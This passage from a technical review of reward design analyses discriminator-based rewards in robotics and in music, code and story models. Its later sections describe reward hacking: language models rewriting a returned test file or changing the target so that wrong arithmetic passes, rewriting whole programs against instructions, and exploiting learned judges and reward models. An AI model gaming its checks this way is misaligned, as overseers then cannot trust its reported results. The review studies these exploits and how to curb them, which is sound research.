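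*Manipulate as Human* (Ma, Tian and Gao, 2025), which trained a hammering arm on five short videos of people hammering, is a more extreme case. The task reward can far outweigh the style reward, although their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. One part of the task reward is for moving the hammer close to the nail and the other is for the force of the strike, which has its own weight of 100,000. A strike at full force therefore earns 60,000, while the style reward can add at most 61 over a whole episode of 152 steps.

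The style reward still made a large difference. With it, the arm delivered an impulse of 4,238 to the nail, compared with 2,507 without it, and moved much more like a person. The reward formula may explain this. Until the hammer touches the nail, the arm earns at most 0.6 per step for the task and 0.4 for style, so style can influence which movements the arm tries first. The force reward also stops rising at a set force, so style can decide between strikes that reach it. In this system, the style reward probably helped the arm discover the human backswing without seriously competing with the task.

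*FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights independent of the rewards' units in two of its four tasks. The training program estimates how much better each action did than expected, separately for the task reward, the style reward and smoothness. It rescales each set of estimates to the same spread before applying the weights, so a reward measured in thousands doesn't have more influence than one that stays below 1 just because its numbers are larger. With a discriminator, this could cause trouble late in training, because once the agent closely matches the examples, the remaining differences in its score are mostly noise, and rescaling would enlarge them.

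### Whether a style reward makes tuning easier

Another reason robot engineers often give for using AMP is that a discriminator could replace many separately weighted penalties with a single comparison to human motion. A walking robot may have a dozen of these penalties for jerky, strenuous or unsafe movement. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) claim in *T-GMP* that a style reward made their humanoid "significantly less sensitive to reward weighting", and that they could reuse one set of weights in later training runs with little adjustment.

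They do not show results for different weights. Testing the claim would require, for example, halving and doubling each weight, with and without the style reward, and comparing how much the results vary. Their list of weights includes twelve other terms set by hand but omits the weight on the style reward. *DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes the same claim in reverse, reporting that training without the style reward was more sensitive to tuning and took longer to adjust. This is also an observation made without a sweep, and the paper does not give values for the two mixing weights.

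Both papers measure the effect of including the style reward at all. In *DAMP*, a simulated humanoid moved on to harder terrain whenever it covered more than half the required distance. With the style reward, it reached an average level of 5.76 on stairs, 5.84 on slopes and 5.89 on rough ground. Without the style reward or adversarial training, it reached 4.74, 4.89 and 4.32.

The results in *T-GMP* are more mixed. The table gives the percentage of successful crossings on four of its seven terrains.

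| Method | Narrow beam | Raised stage | Stairs up | Stairs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style reward | 79.7 | 93.4 | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| Standard AMP | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 82.6 |
| Full T-GMP | 96.9 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 93.8 |

Standard AMP helped on the beam and going up stairs but hurt on the stage and going down stairs. The full method gives the discriminator a height map of the ground, so it compares the robot on stairs with people on stairs. The method also penalises poor foot placement, and without that penalty its success going down stairs fell to 85.9%. The full method's higher scores suggest that some of the conflict between style and task came from comparing the robot with the wrong examples, which changing the weight would not correct.

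### Task success and style measured separately

A tennis experiment by Cheng and colleagues clearly separates the two measures. A simulated humanoid had to return balls to a target, and it received the task reward only around the moment of contact. The researchers compared AMP with their own method, which uses a pretrained generative model instead of a discriminator. The model generates a more human version of the humanoid's recent movement, and the humanoid earns reward for staying close to that version. They tested two versions of each method, one of which also received the planned point, direction and time of contact. In the last column, 1 would mean that the humanoid's motion differed from the human data no more than two samples of that data differ from each other.

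| Style reward | Receives contact plan | Balls struck | Landing error | Distance from human motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% | 6.2 m | 311 |
| AMP | No | 3% | 6.8 m | 9.0 |
| AMP | Yes | 59% | 0.82 m | 5.6 |
| Generative model | No | 7% | 6.9 m | 32.3 |
| Generative model | Yes | 81% | 0.44 m | 14.5 |

With AMP but no contact plan, the robot moved far more like a person than the robot with no style reward but hit even fewer balls, a clear case of drift towards resemblance. Adding the plan improved both measures, because a good swing at the wrong time no longer counted as a good match. With the plan, AMP stayed closer to the human data than the generative model, which hit more balls. The weights weren't varied in this comparison, so the difference could come from the methods or from how strongly each style reward counted.

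In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues removed the style reward from part of the body, in effect setting its weight there to zero. The robot had to walk to a goal in one of 14 unusual styles. When the style reward covered only the legs, the upper body's distance from the human data rose from 16.7 to 735, while the legs' distance rose only from 6.3 to 9.0. The upper body therefore lost the style when the reward no longer covered it. The robot reached every goal with either reward, so the exact weight may matter little on a task this easy.

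Harder tasks are less forgiving, as the failure of Wen and colleagues' humanoid on stairs with half of the weight on style showed.

Freezing an AMP discriminator can also make a useful style reward harmful, even at the same nominal weight. When Cheng and colleagues reused a frozen discriminator from a steering task to train a robot to reach a goal, the distance between the robot's motion and human motion rose from 1.91 to 316. The distance was 233 for a robot with no style reward.

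### Learning from the agent's own best episodes

Some earlier studies added a discriminator to help agents find rare rewards, not to control style. Guo, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning*, used no human examples. Their program stores the episodes in which the agent earned the most task reward and trains a discriminator to distinguish them from its current behaviour. With the labels used here, the reward at each step is

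r − α log(1 − D),

where r is the task reward and α the mixing weight. Because task return determines which episodes become examples, the examples improve as the agent does, and resemblance stays closer to success than it would with a fixed set of recordings.

In one small environment, an agent moves around a plane and collects objects worth 5 or 10 points while avoiding others that subtract 5 points. An agent trained on the task reward alone soon settled on collecting one 10-point object, perhaps because the penalties nearby discouraged it from exploring further. An agent that also received the discriminator reward learned more slowly at first but eventually collected two.

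On simulated robots, the combined reward did better than the task reward alone in most tasks. When the researchers delayed the task reward to arrive only every 20 steps, the combination did much better in all of them. This is good evidence that the added reward helps when the task reward is delayed, but weaker evidence that the agent learned from its best episodes, because survival bias alone could help many of these robots. Training an agent with a constant bonus in place of the discriminator would have separated the two effects.

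The researchers searched over weights of 0.02, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 but did not report how the results differed. For a simulated humanoid, they used the task reward alone for the first 2 million steps, then raised the weight α to 0.02 by step 3 million. This is the reverse of annealing, and it is plausible because an agent's best early episodes may not be worth copying, but they did not compare it with a constant weight. They did test different sizes for the store of good episodes, and both 500 and 5,000 steps worked poorly. A larger store gives the discriminator more data but lets in worse episodes.

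### Reducing imitation as the agent succeeds

*Policy Optimization with Demonstrations* (Kang, Jie and Feng, 2018) also combined a discriminator reward with a rare task reward, but used expert demonstrations. The discriminator draws the agent towards situations that the expert visited, where it is more likely to find the task reward. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2019) points out that a designer has to set the weights in this method by hand, and proposes a schedule that adjusts itself.

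In one method, the program decides at the start of each episode whether to include the imitation reward. If the agent currently succeeds in a fraction v of episodes, the program includes the reward with probability 1 − v. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time therefore receives it in about one episode in five. The agent's input indicates whether the reward is included, so the agent can learn to imitate when it is and pursue only the task when it isn't.

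Żołna and colleagues compared this schedule with leaving the imitation reward on, in one of the few direct tests of a changing weight. The agents had to reach a goal in grid worlds, where the expert and the learner could have different sets of moves, as different chess pieces do. The schedule consistently improved the success rate. When the learner could make all the expert's moves and more, it also reached the goal in about 15% fewer steps, because it could use moves that the discriminator would have penalised. In a three-dimensional game, the schedule reduced the number of steps by about 10% when the learner and expert had the same controls, and by up to 50% when the learner could not turn left.

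The schedule failed when the learner and the expert shared no moves and the discriminator compared consecutive positions, because the discriminator could then recognise the learner from any single step. This kept the success rate from rising above 5%, and since the schedule depended on success, the program almost never switched the imitation reward off.

The experiments also show that the zero point of the reward matters as much as its weight. Żołna and colleagues gave both rewards a weight of 1 and found that training usually failed with −log(1 − D) in its usual form, which is always positive. With this reward, an agent can earn more by wandering than by reaching the goal. Their discount was 0.9, reaching the goal earned 1, and episodes in one of the grid worlds lasted at most 26 steps. If D is 1/2 throughout, an agent that reaches the goal on its tenth step has a return of about 4.9, while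 an agent that wanders until time runs out has a return of about 6.4, even after losing 1 point for failing. Subtracting 0.69 from every imitation reward, as the researchers did, changes the two returns to 0.39 and −0.07, which makes reaching the goal the better behaviour without changing the weight.

### Misweighted rewards and more capable agents

Even a weight that works in testing may stop working when the agent improves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this with flawed rewards they wrote by hand instead of discriminators. One kind of flaw is misweighting, where the proxy includes everything the designer cares about but in the wrong proportions. For example, a designer might want a traffic controller to produce both short commutes and gentle acceleration, but give acceleration too little weight in the reward. In the other kinds, the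 reward measures the wrong quantity or covers too small an area.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification: Mapping and Mitigating Misaligned Models" tested proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in an Atari game. In each, it measured the proxy reward and the true reward separately while varying the agent's capability through its network size, training length, action precision or observation quality. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a certain point.

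The best-known of these drops is the slip-road case described earlier, in which smaller networks let cars merge and larger ones learned to block them. The proxy in that case measured the wrong quantity, so it is not direct evidence about weights. The same could happen with weights, because an agent too weak to find an exploit behaves well even when the weights favour the exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues later compared penalties in three of these simulations but did not vary the agent's capability.

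### Tuning by trial and error

Designers usually choose weights by training an agent, watching the result and adjusting. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) examined this habit in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a grid world in which an agent has to find food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true measure of success is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry. The designer chooses a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

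In computer experiments, rewards that worked best with one learning algorithm or set of training settings were often not the best with another. The researchers then watched experienced practitioners design rewards for the same task and found similar overfitting. Many had judged how good each situation was relative to the others, without considering how rewards add up over an episode. Judged this way, a small positive reward for being halfway to the goal seems reasonable, but it can create the kind of loop described earlier.

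Using the same weights between rewards for different algorithms can distort comparisons between them. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* compares SAC and PPO on a four-legged robot with the same weights. SAC earned the higher imitation reward, but a different weight might have suited PPO better.

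## Experiments that add a discriminator to a flawed task reward

In most of the robot experiments, the designers trusted the task reward, and the risk was that the style reward would pull the agent away from it. Experiments with music, code and stories have tested the opposite case, in which the agent exploits the task reward and the discriminator discourages this.

### Repeated chords in live accompaniment

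In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. The model chooses a chord for every sixteenth note without knowing which notes come next. They first trained it on pairs of melodies and chords from pop and folk songs, then used reinforcement learning. Most of the task reward comes from other learned models, which score how well the chords fit the melody.

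The model learned to score well by repeating a few simple chords, which fitted the melody but made a dull accompaniment. The reward already penalized playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but a model can avoid that penalty by alternating between two chords. One musician said that a system trained this way "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

Generative Adversarial Post-Training, or GAPT, adds a discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those in the songs. The total reward is the equally weighted sum of the coherence score, the rule-based penalties and −log(1 − D). The discriminator receives only the chords, so a sequence can look realistic and still clash with the melody, which the coherence score is meant to prevent.

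Wu and colleagues limit how often the discriminator trains to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy. During the first 200 policy updates, it trains once every five updates. After that, it trains only when the average discriminator reward over the last three updates exceeds 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63 if all sequences score alike. In a run of 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator trained 67 times, 27 of them after the first 200 updates. Although it was frozen for most of the run, a policy that learned to exploit it would raise the average reward and trigger more discriminator training.

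### Harmony, diversity and the musicians' ratings

The table compares GAPT with an otherwise identical model trained without the discriminator. Harmony is the share of the melody's sounding time spent on notes that belong to the current chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct patterns in a set of sequences. The two middle rows are averages over three training runs.

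| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unseen collection | Diversity, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.477 | 20.9 | 0.445 | 8.1 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 25.5 | 0.470 | 11.1 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored much of the diversity that reinforcement learning had removed. It also did so when Wu and colleagues switched to a different learning algorithm, raising diversity from 16.9 to 26.6 on the test songs. The evidence for better harmony is weaker, because the gain of 0.020 on the test songs is barely larger than the standard deviation between GAPT's runs (0.017). More diversity is not always better. On the unseen collection, GAPT's chords had almost the same diversity as those in the original songs, while the supervised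 model's chords were more varied than the originals.

Both versions had a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness, but these did not prevent the repetition. Wu and colleagues call the KL penalty insufficient, although this comparison tested only one penalty weight.

Twelve experienced musicians also played with three systems: GAPT, the supervised model and a reproduction of ReaLchords, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning. GAPT had the highest average ratings for how well the harmony matched, how quickly the system adapted and how much control the musicians felt they had. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control, but not for harmony. Besides having no discriminator, ReaLchords lacked the bonus for randomness and had trained on only one of GAPT's three song collections. Only the simulations tested a version of GAPT that lacked just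 the discriminator, so the musicians' ratings don't show how much the discriminator contributed.

In further simulations, doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony on the test songs from 0.497 to 0.456 and slightly lowered diversity. Removing the rule-based penalties led to a new exploit, in which the model produced sequences that broke the format for writing chords. Such sequences never occur in the songs, so they should be easy for a discriminator to recognise. The model may have produced them anyway because the rewards are added together, so a high coherence score can make up for a low D.

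A discriminator given both the melody and the chords worked less well, with a diversity of 23.5 on the test songs. Wu and colleagues suspect that it memorised particular pairs of melody and chords, much as the robot discriminators memorised block positions.

### Bug fixes and stories

Damani and colleagues tested their gated reward, a method they call VARL, on three tasks.

In the first experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to fix bugs in programs written for coding competitions, using 22,000 buggy programs that were each paired with a human-written fix. When trained on the unit tests alone, the model often rewrote the whole program, although it was instructed not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the unit tests alone, and its edits were close in size to people's. Supervised training and training on D alone both produced small edits but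 improved accuracy little. The discriminator had evidently learned to recognize edits that look human, but not to judge whether they fix the bug.

For stories, the check is a language model judge that picks the better of two stories, one by the model being trained and one by a person. When this judge was the only reward, the trained model's stories became very similar to each other. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, which almost never happened with the other methods. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by a stronger model not used in training. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones in features such as genre, tone and pacing.

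When Damani and colleagues gave the story discriminator the full text instead of short descriptions, it relied heavily on length. Story length then swung widely during training, and the judge's reward was lower. The discriminator kept training, unlike the frozen one in GAD, so continued training alone did not stop it from relying on length.

### A test that the model can edit

The third task has a deliberate loophole. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model some numbers and a target, and asks for an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. With 2, 29 and 54, for example, the model can reach 56 as 54 / 2 + 29. The model returns both a solution file and a test file, so it can pass without solving the problem by rewriting the test to always succeed or by changing the target to a number it can reach. Because arithmetic is easy to check,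 researchers can measure the true objective exactly.

A model can learn this exploit from training examples that were not meant to teach it. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the returned test. About 1.2% of them were hacks, which the filter could not remove because hacks also pass the test. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. After supervised training on the o4-mini solutions, several of the others also learned to hack, and one hacked in over 96% of its final answers.

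Damani and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters and a set of examples, 10% of which were hacks. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning on the returned test produced hacking rates above 96% with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. VARL produced a hacking rate of about 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, almost as high as training on the original test did.

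Damani and colleagues measured hacking with the original test, which would miss a changed target if it takes the target from the solution file. Khalifa and colleagues found that the same base model, trained without the supervised stage, hacked only by changing the target. But their model that had learned from hacked examples almost always edited the test instead, so the original test may have missed few hacks here.

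### Why hacking rose and then fell

VARL's hacking rate rose briefly around step 30 of training, then dropped to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to recognize them as the model's work, which lowered the reward for hacking. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the discriminator's output, D, depends only on whether an answer is a hack, and 10% of the examples are hacks. The optimal D then depends on the fraction of the model's passing answers that are hacks.

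| Hacks among the model's passing answers | D for a hack | D for an honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

When half of the model's passing answers are hacks, an honest solution receives almost four times as much reward as a hack. But a hack receives more than an honest solution when hacks are rarer than in the examples. A perfect discriminator of this kind would therefore push the model towards hacking in 10% of its passing answers, the same rate as in the examples, but the measured rate was far lower.

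The real discriminator reads the whole answer, so it may have recognised the model's hacks by details that o4-mini's hacks lacked. It also trains on recent answers and a random sample of all earlier passing answers, which would keep some old hacks in its training data. It stops training whenever its accuracy on the latest answers reaches 80%. Damani and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, and another run with hacked examples might not reach such a low rate.

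Other methods also reduce this exploit. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the examples before supervised training, a 7-billion-parameter model hardly ever hacked and solved about 78% of the problems. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each hack during reinforcement learning reduced hacking to below 20% while accuracy kept improving. Telling the model not to change the test also reduced hacking, but the stricter wording reduced accuracy to zero. Filtering requires a reliable check of the examples, and the penalty requires a way to detect hacks. Detection is easy here because every hack changes a file in a forbidden way. A discriminator requires neither, so it could be more useful against exploits that nobody has thought to look for.

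### Why the KL penalty failed

Damani and colleagues argue that the KL penalty fails because it focuses on individual tokens. A hacked answer can reuse most of the wording of an ordinary answer, so it adds little KL divergence, but a discriminator that takes in the whole answer can easily detect that the test has changed.

A more basic problem is that a KL penalty doesn't favor solutions over hacks that earn the same reward. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward / β), where β is the penalty weight. Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and hacks the test once in 100. Both answers earn a reward of 1, so both probabilities grow by the same factor. Hacks remain ten times as common as solutions at every β, and a stronger penalty only makes both rarer.

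The gated reward separates the hack from the solution. If D is 0.1 for the hack and 0.5 for the solution, a penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies the solution's advantage by exp(0.4 / 0.1), or about 55, which makes solutions about five times as common as hacks.

### Sum against product

Damani and colleagues also tried adding D to the check instead of multiplying them. A hack that the discriminator recognises gets a very different reward under each method. The table assumes D is near 0 for such a hack and 0.5 for any honest attempt.

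| Answer | Check | D | Check + D | Check × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected hack | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honest success | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With the sum of the task and discriminator rewards, a model that honestly solves a fraction p of the problems earns 0.5 + p on average, and a model that always hacks earns 1. At the starting accuracy of 20%, honest attempts earn 0.7, and hacking earns more until accuracy exceeds 50%. With the product, honest attempts earn 0.5p on average and hacking earns 0, so honest attempts earn more at any accuracy above zero.

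The experiments fit this account. On Countdown-Code, the sum did substantially worse than the product. On bug fixing, the two did about equally well, probably because the task had no easy hack and D rose steadily as edits became smaller. But the experiments tested only one weight for the sum. If D counted double, honest attempts would earn 1 + p and hacking would still earn 1, so a heavier weight might have closed some of the gap with the product.

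### Why the reward is D itself

Some discriminator reward formulas that work for imitation fail when multiplied by a pass/fail check. A failed answer always earns 0, so a passing answer needs a positive reward. The log ratio, log D − log(1 − D), is negative whenever D is below 1/2. A patch that passes the tests with D = 0.1 would earn −2.20, so the model would earn more by submitting a broken patch.

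With an optimal discriminator, the average log ratio over the passing answers is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is at most zero. A model that failed every test would therefore earn at least as much as one that passed them all. The reward −log(1 − D) avoids this because it is always positive, but it has no upper limit, so a few answers with D close to 1 can dominate training. D itself is positive and at most 1. Damani and colleagues show that its average is 1/2 when the model's answers match the examples and approaches 0 when the two have nothing in common.

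The proof mistakenly calculates the expected reward by multiplying the pass rate by the average of D over all the model's answers, when it should average D only over the answers that pass. Suppose half of the answers pass, with D = 0.2, and the other half fail, with D = 0.8. The true expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but the proof's formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The argument works once the average is restricted to passing answers, and the program already trains the discriminator only on those. The reward therefore encourages the model to make its passing answers resemble the examples, but does not encourage this for failing answers.

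### Hacks that look human, and good work that does not

The gate removes the reward for a hack only if the hack looks unlike the examples. In bug fixing, a one-line patch that returns the expected output for a tested input may look much like an ordinary human fix. If the discriminator gives it D = 0.5, it earns as much as a real repair. The problem is worse when the examples include hacks, because the discriminator then learns to score similar hacks highly.

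The opposite error affects good solutions that people seldom write. The gated reward can favour a less reliable method if its solutions look more human. Damani and colleagues describe resemblance as secondary to correctness under this reward, which is true of any single answer, since a failure never earns more than a pass, but need not be true of a strategy. Suppose rewriting a program always fixes the bug and has D = 0.1, while a small patch has D = 0.5 but works only 30% of the time. The rewrite earns 0.1 on average and the patch 0.15, so training favours the method that usually fails. VARL fixed bugs about as accurately as training on the tests alone, so this effect was small there. It could be larger on tasks where the best solutions look nothing like human work.

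The exploits in both GAPT and VARL, such as repeated chords and a rewritten test, were also easy to distinguish from the examples, so the experiments provide little evidence about exploits that are harder to recognise.

### Replacing the checker

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that uses no checker during training. A critic compares an expert's answer with the model's and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic and the model are the same network with different prompts. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward unless the critic is more than 55% sure. The model receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie.

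A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RARO solved 54.4% of a set of arithmetic puzzles, compared with 57.7% for training with a checker and 40.7% for supervised training. These puzzles resemble Countdown-Code but have no test file to edit. On harder maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO scored 57.5%, compared with 66.2% for training with a checker. A critic can thus come close to a sound checker when answers are easy to verify, but less so when verifying an answer is nearly as hard as finding it.

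In VARL's bug-fixing test, by contrast, a discriminator alone did not improve accuracy. The difference may arise because RARO's critic writes out its reasoning before deciding, which lets it check the arithmetic. Without this reasoning, the critic output a tie every time, and the smaller model's accuracy on the harder problems was 35.9% instead of 41.3%.

RARO's critic can also forget old exploits if it isn't trained on the model's past answers. Half of its training pairs normally come from a store of all those answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the store, the critic's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps, as the model cycled through answers that the critic misjudged. Eventually the critic labeled every pair a tie, and accuracy was only 35.4%. In poetry writing, where no checker exists, the rewards rose and fell repeatedly even with the store, although the poems improved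 overall.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the check on the final answer and adds a discriminator to score the reasoning. A program cuts each solution into short pieces, and the discriminator judges whether each piece is sound. The reward is the fraction of pieces judged sound, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. The discriminator learns to distinguish the model's reasoning from reference solutions and to give verdicts that match whether the final answer was correct, so its score reflects more than how closely the reasoning resembles the references.

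On the 2024 AIME, an American maths contest, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.0% before reinforcement learning. It reached 56.3% when trained on the final answer alone, 58.6% with a frozen discriminator added and 61.3% with a co-trained one. The difference between the frozen and co-trained discriminators is less than one problem on a 30-problem contest. However, the main results average three training runs, and co-training also did better on the 2025 contest (44.3% against 42.0%).

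Liu and colleagues warn that co-training could lead to reward hacking if the discriminator becomes too lenient and the model learns to write plausible steps with little substance. Their reward adds a score for the steps to a score for the final answer, so a wrong answer in which every step looks sound earns 1, the same as a correct answer in which no step looks sound. The rise in accuracy suggests that reward hacking did not become a serious problem in their runs, but final-answer accuracy does not measure whether the steps became more sound.

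## Reported cases in games, robots and deployed systems

Researchers could count the exploits in Countdown-Code because they had built the loophole themselves. Developers who find an exploit by accident seldom have such counts, and many never publish what they saw. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, 16 of them newly documented. They write that most such stories circulate only as anecdotes or cautionary tales. The collection shows that exploits occur in many branches of machine learning, but it can't show how often, because nobody counted the training runs without one.

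Few of the best-documented cases involve a discriminator. The rewards in these cases include a game score, models of human preference and feedback from users. The classifiers that label a robot's attempts as successes or failures are the most similar to a discriminator.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent was meant to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats, but its reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route and not by making progress round the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human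 players.

OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score meant a good race. Judged by score alone, the agent would have looked like a superhuman racer, although anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing.

The score was a hand-written reward, so errors in a learned scorer didn't cause the failure. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based, as happened with the bicycle agent. This explains why circling earned a high reward. However, OpenAI mentions no separate reward for finishing. If there was none, the points had no task reward to distort, and the score was just a poor proxy for the true objective.

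OpenAI suggested remedies but did not report trying them on this game. The first was to learn from demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays tries to finish the course. A discriminator trained on human races should give circling in the lagoon a low score because people seldom do it, and it can curb other rarely used exploits for the same reason. OpenAI also warned that a reward computed by a neural network could be high in situations that match no sensible goal.

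### A grasp that only looked right

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described an exploit of a learned reward. A simulated robot, trained with the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues, was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it held its gripper in front of the object, where the camera's view made a grasp seem to be taking place. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

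The people judging the grasp made the mistake, so a reward model that predicted their judgements perfectly would still have rewarded the false grasp. The method keeps collecting comparisons as the agent learns, but more comparisons would not help if people kept making the same mistake. A discriminator could not correct the mistake either if its only input were the same camera view and real and false grasps looked identical there. In Xu and Denil's case, by contrast, the arm that blocked the camera exploited a reward model in states unlike its training data.

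### Success classifiers on real robots

Robot engineers often train a classifier on images of success and failure and give the robot log p as its reward, where p is the estimated probability that the task is finished. The classifier's labels record whether the task succeeded, unlike a discriminator's labels. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) warned that an agent can learn to exploit such a classifier just as it can exploit a hand-written reward. *SERL* (2024), a paper on robot learning software, explains that an agent seeking a high p can find states that fool the classifier.

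Fu, Singh and colleagues proposed VICE, which trains the classifier as a discriminator alongside the agent. It uses images of success as positive examples and the agent's own states as negatives. If the agent finds a state that fools the classifier, that state is soon added to the training data as a negative. The agent's real successes are also labeled as negatives, which is the problem that Xu and Denil's loss addresses.

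Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, tested both approaches on a real robot arm. At regular intervals, their program also showed the user the new state that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, and the user said whether it was one. This focused the user's effort on the states where a false positive would do most harm. Each run needed only 25 to 75 answers. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

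| Task | Fixed classifier | With questions | VICE | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The fixed classifier had a success rate of zero on every task, but this doesn't prove that the robot had found an exploit. In a simulated door-opening task, agents trained on the true success signal also failed in most runs. They couldn't have exploited that signal, so they must have failed for another reason, probably because they rarely reached the goal by chance. Agents trained with the fixed classifier may have had the same difficulty. The results for the combined method are clearer. On two of the three tasks, neither retraining on the agent's states nor asking the user was enough alone.

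Some engineers still freeze the classifier and try to anticipate its mistakes. *PAKT* (2026) describes training such a classifier on about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. The negatives include near misses, such as a computer memory module that is only partly inserted or is touching the wrong slot. This guards only against failures the engineers thought to record.

### The right action on the wrong object

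Newer reward models score many tasks from camera images and a written instruction. *Robometer* (2026) reports that one of them, RoboReward, often gave its top score when a robot handled the wrong object in a cluttered scene. In one training experiment, RoboReward marked 45 failed episodes as successes and correctly identified only 6 successes. The paper's own model, also called Robometer, correctly identified 18 successes and marked no failed episodes as successes.

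Robometer had a similar weakness on a different task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated arm the task of opening the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. At the start, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. They then trained it with different rewards, keeping each reward model frozen. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

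| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A designer who tracked only success would have seen an improvement with all three. Robometer would also have looked good on the usual check of a reward model's accuracy, since it scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

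Training favoured the wrong drawer because most other failures scored much lower. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and about 0.18 for other failures. Under the KL-penalty formula given earlier, with a weight of 0.5, these scores multiply the shares of successes and wrong drawers by about 3.6 and 3.4 before rescaling, and the share of other failures by only 1.4. This simplified calculation predicts that successes rise from 17% to 30% of episodes and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%. The measured shares after training were about 27% and 25%.

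The same reasoning gives a test that designers can run before training. They record the untrained policy's episodes and check whether the exploit scores higher than the behaviour it would replace. Luo and colleagues applied this test to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. All nine predictions were correct, including seven made in advance. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the test predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. The test requires someone to label the exploit, so it can't predict one that nobody has thought of.

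The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Over 120 trials per condition, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. To fix this, Luo and colleagues returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position in the simulator, re-rendered the images and scored those, so that opening the upper drawer earned no credit. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the physical robot. Because the comparisons changed only the reward, they are far better evidence of the cause than a chance observation would be.

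### Apologies and degraded pictures

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an exploit in a language model trained on human preferences. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model learned to keep apologising, and training collapsed. This is a single illustrated case, without figures for how often the model apologised.

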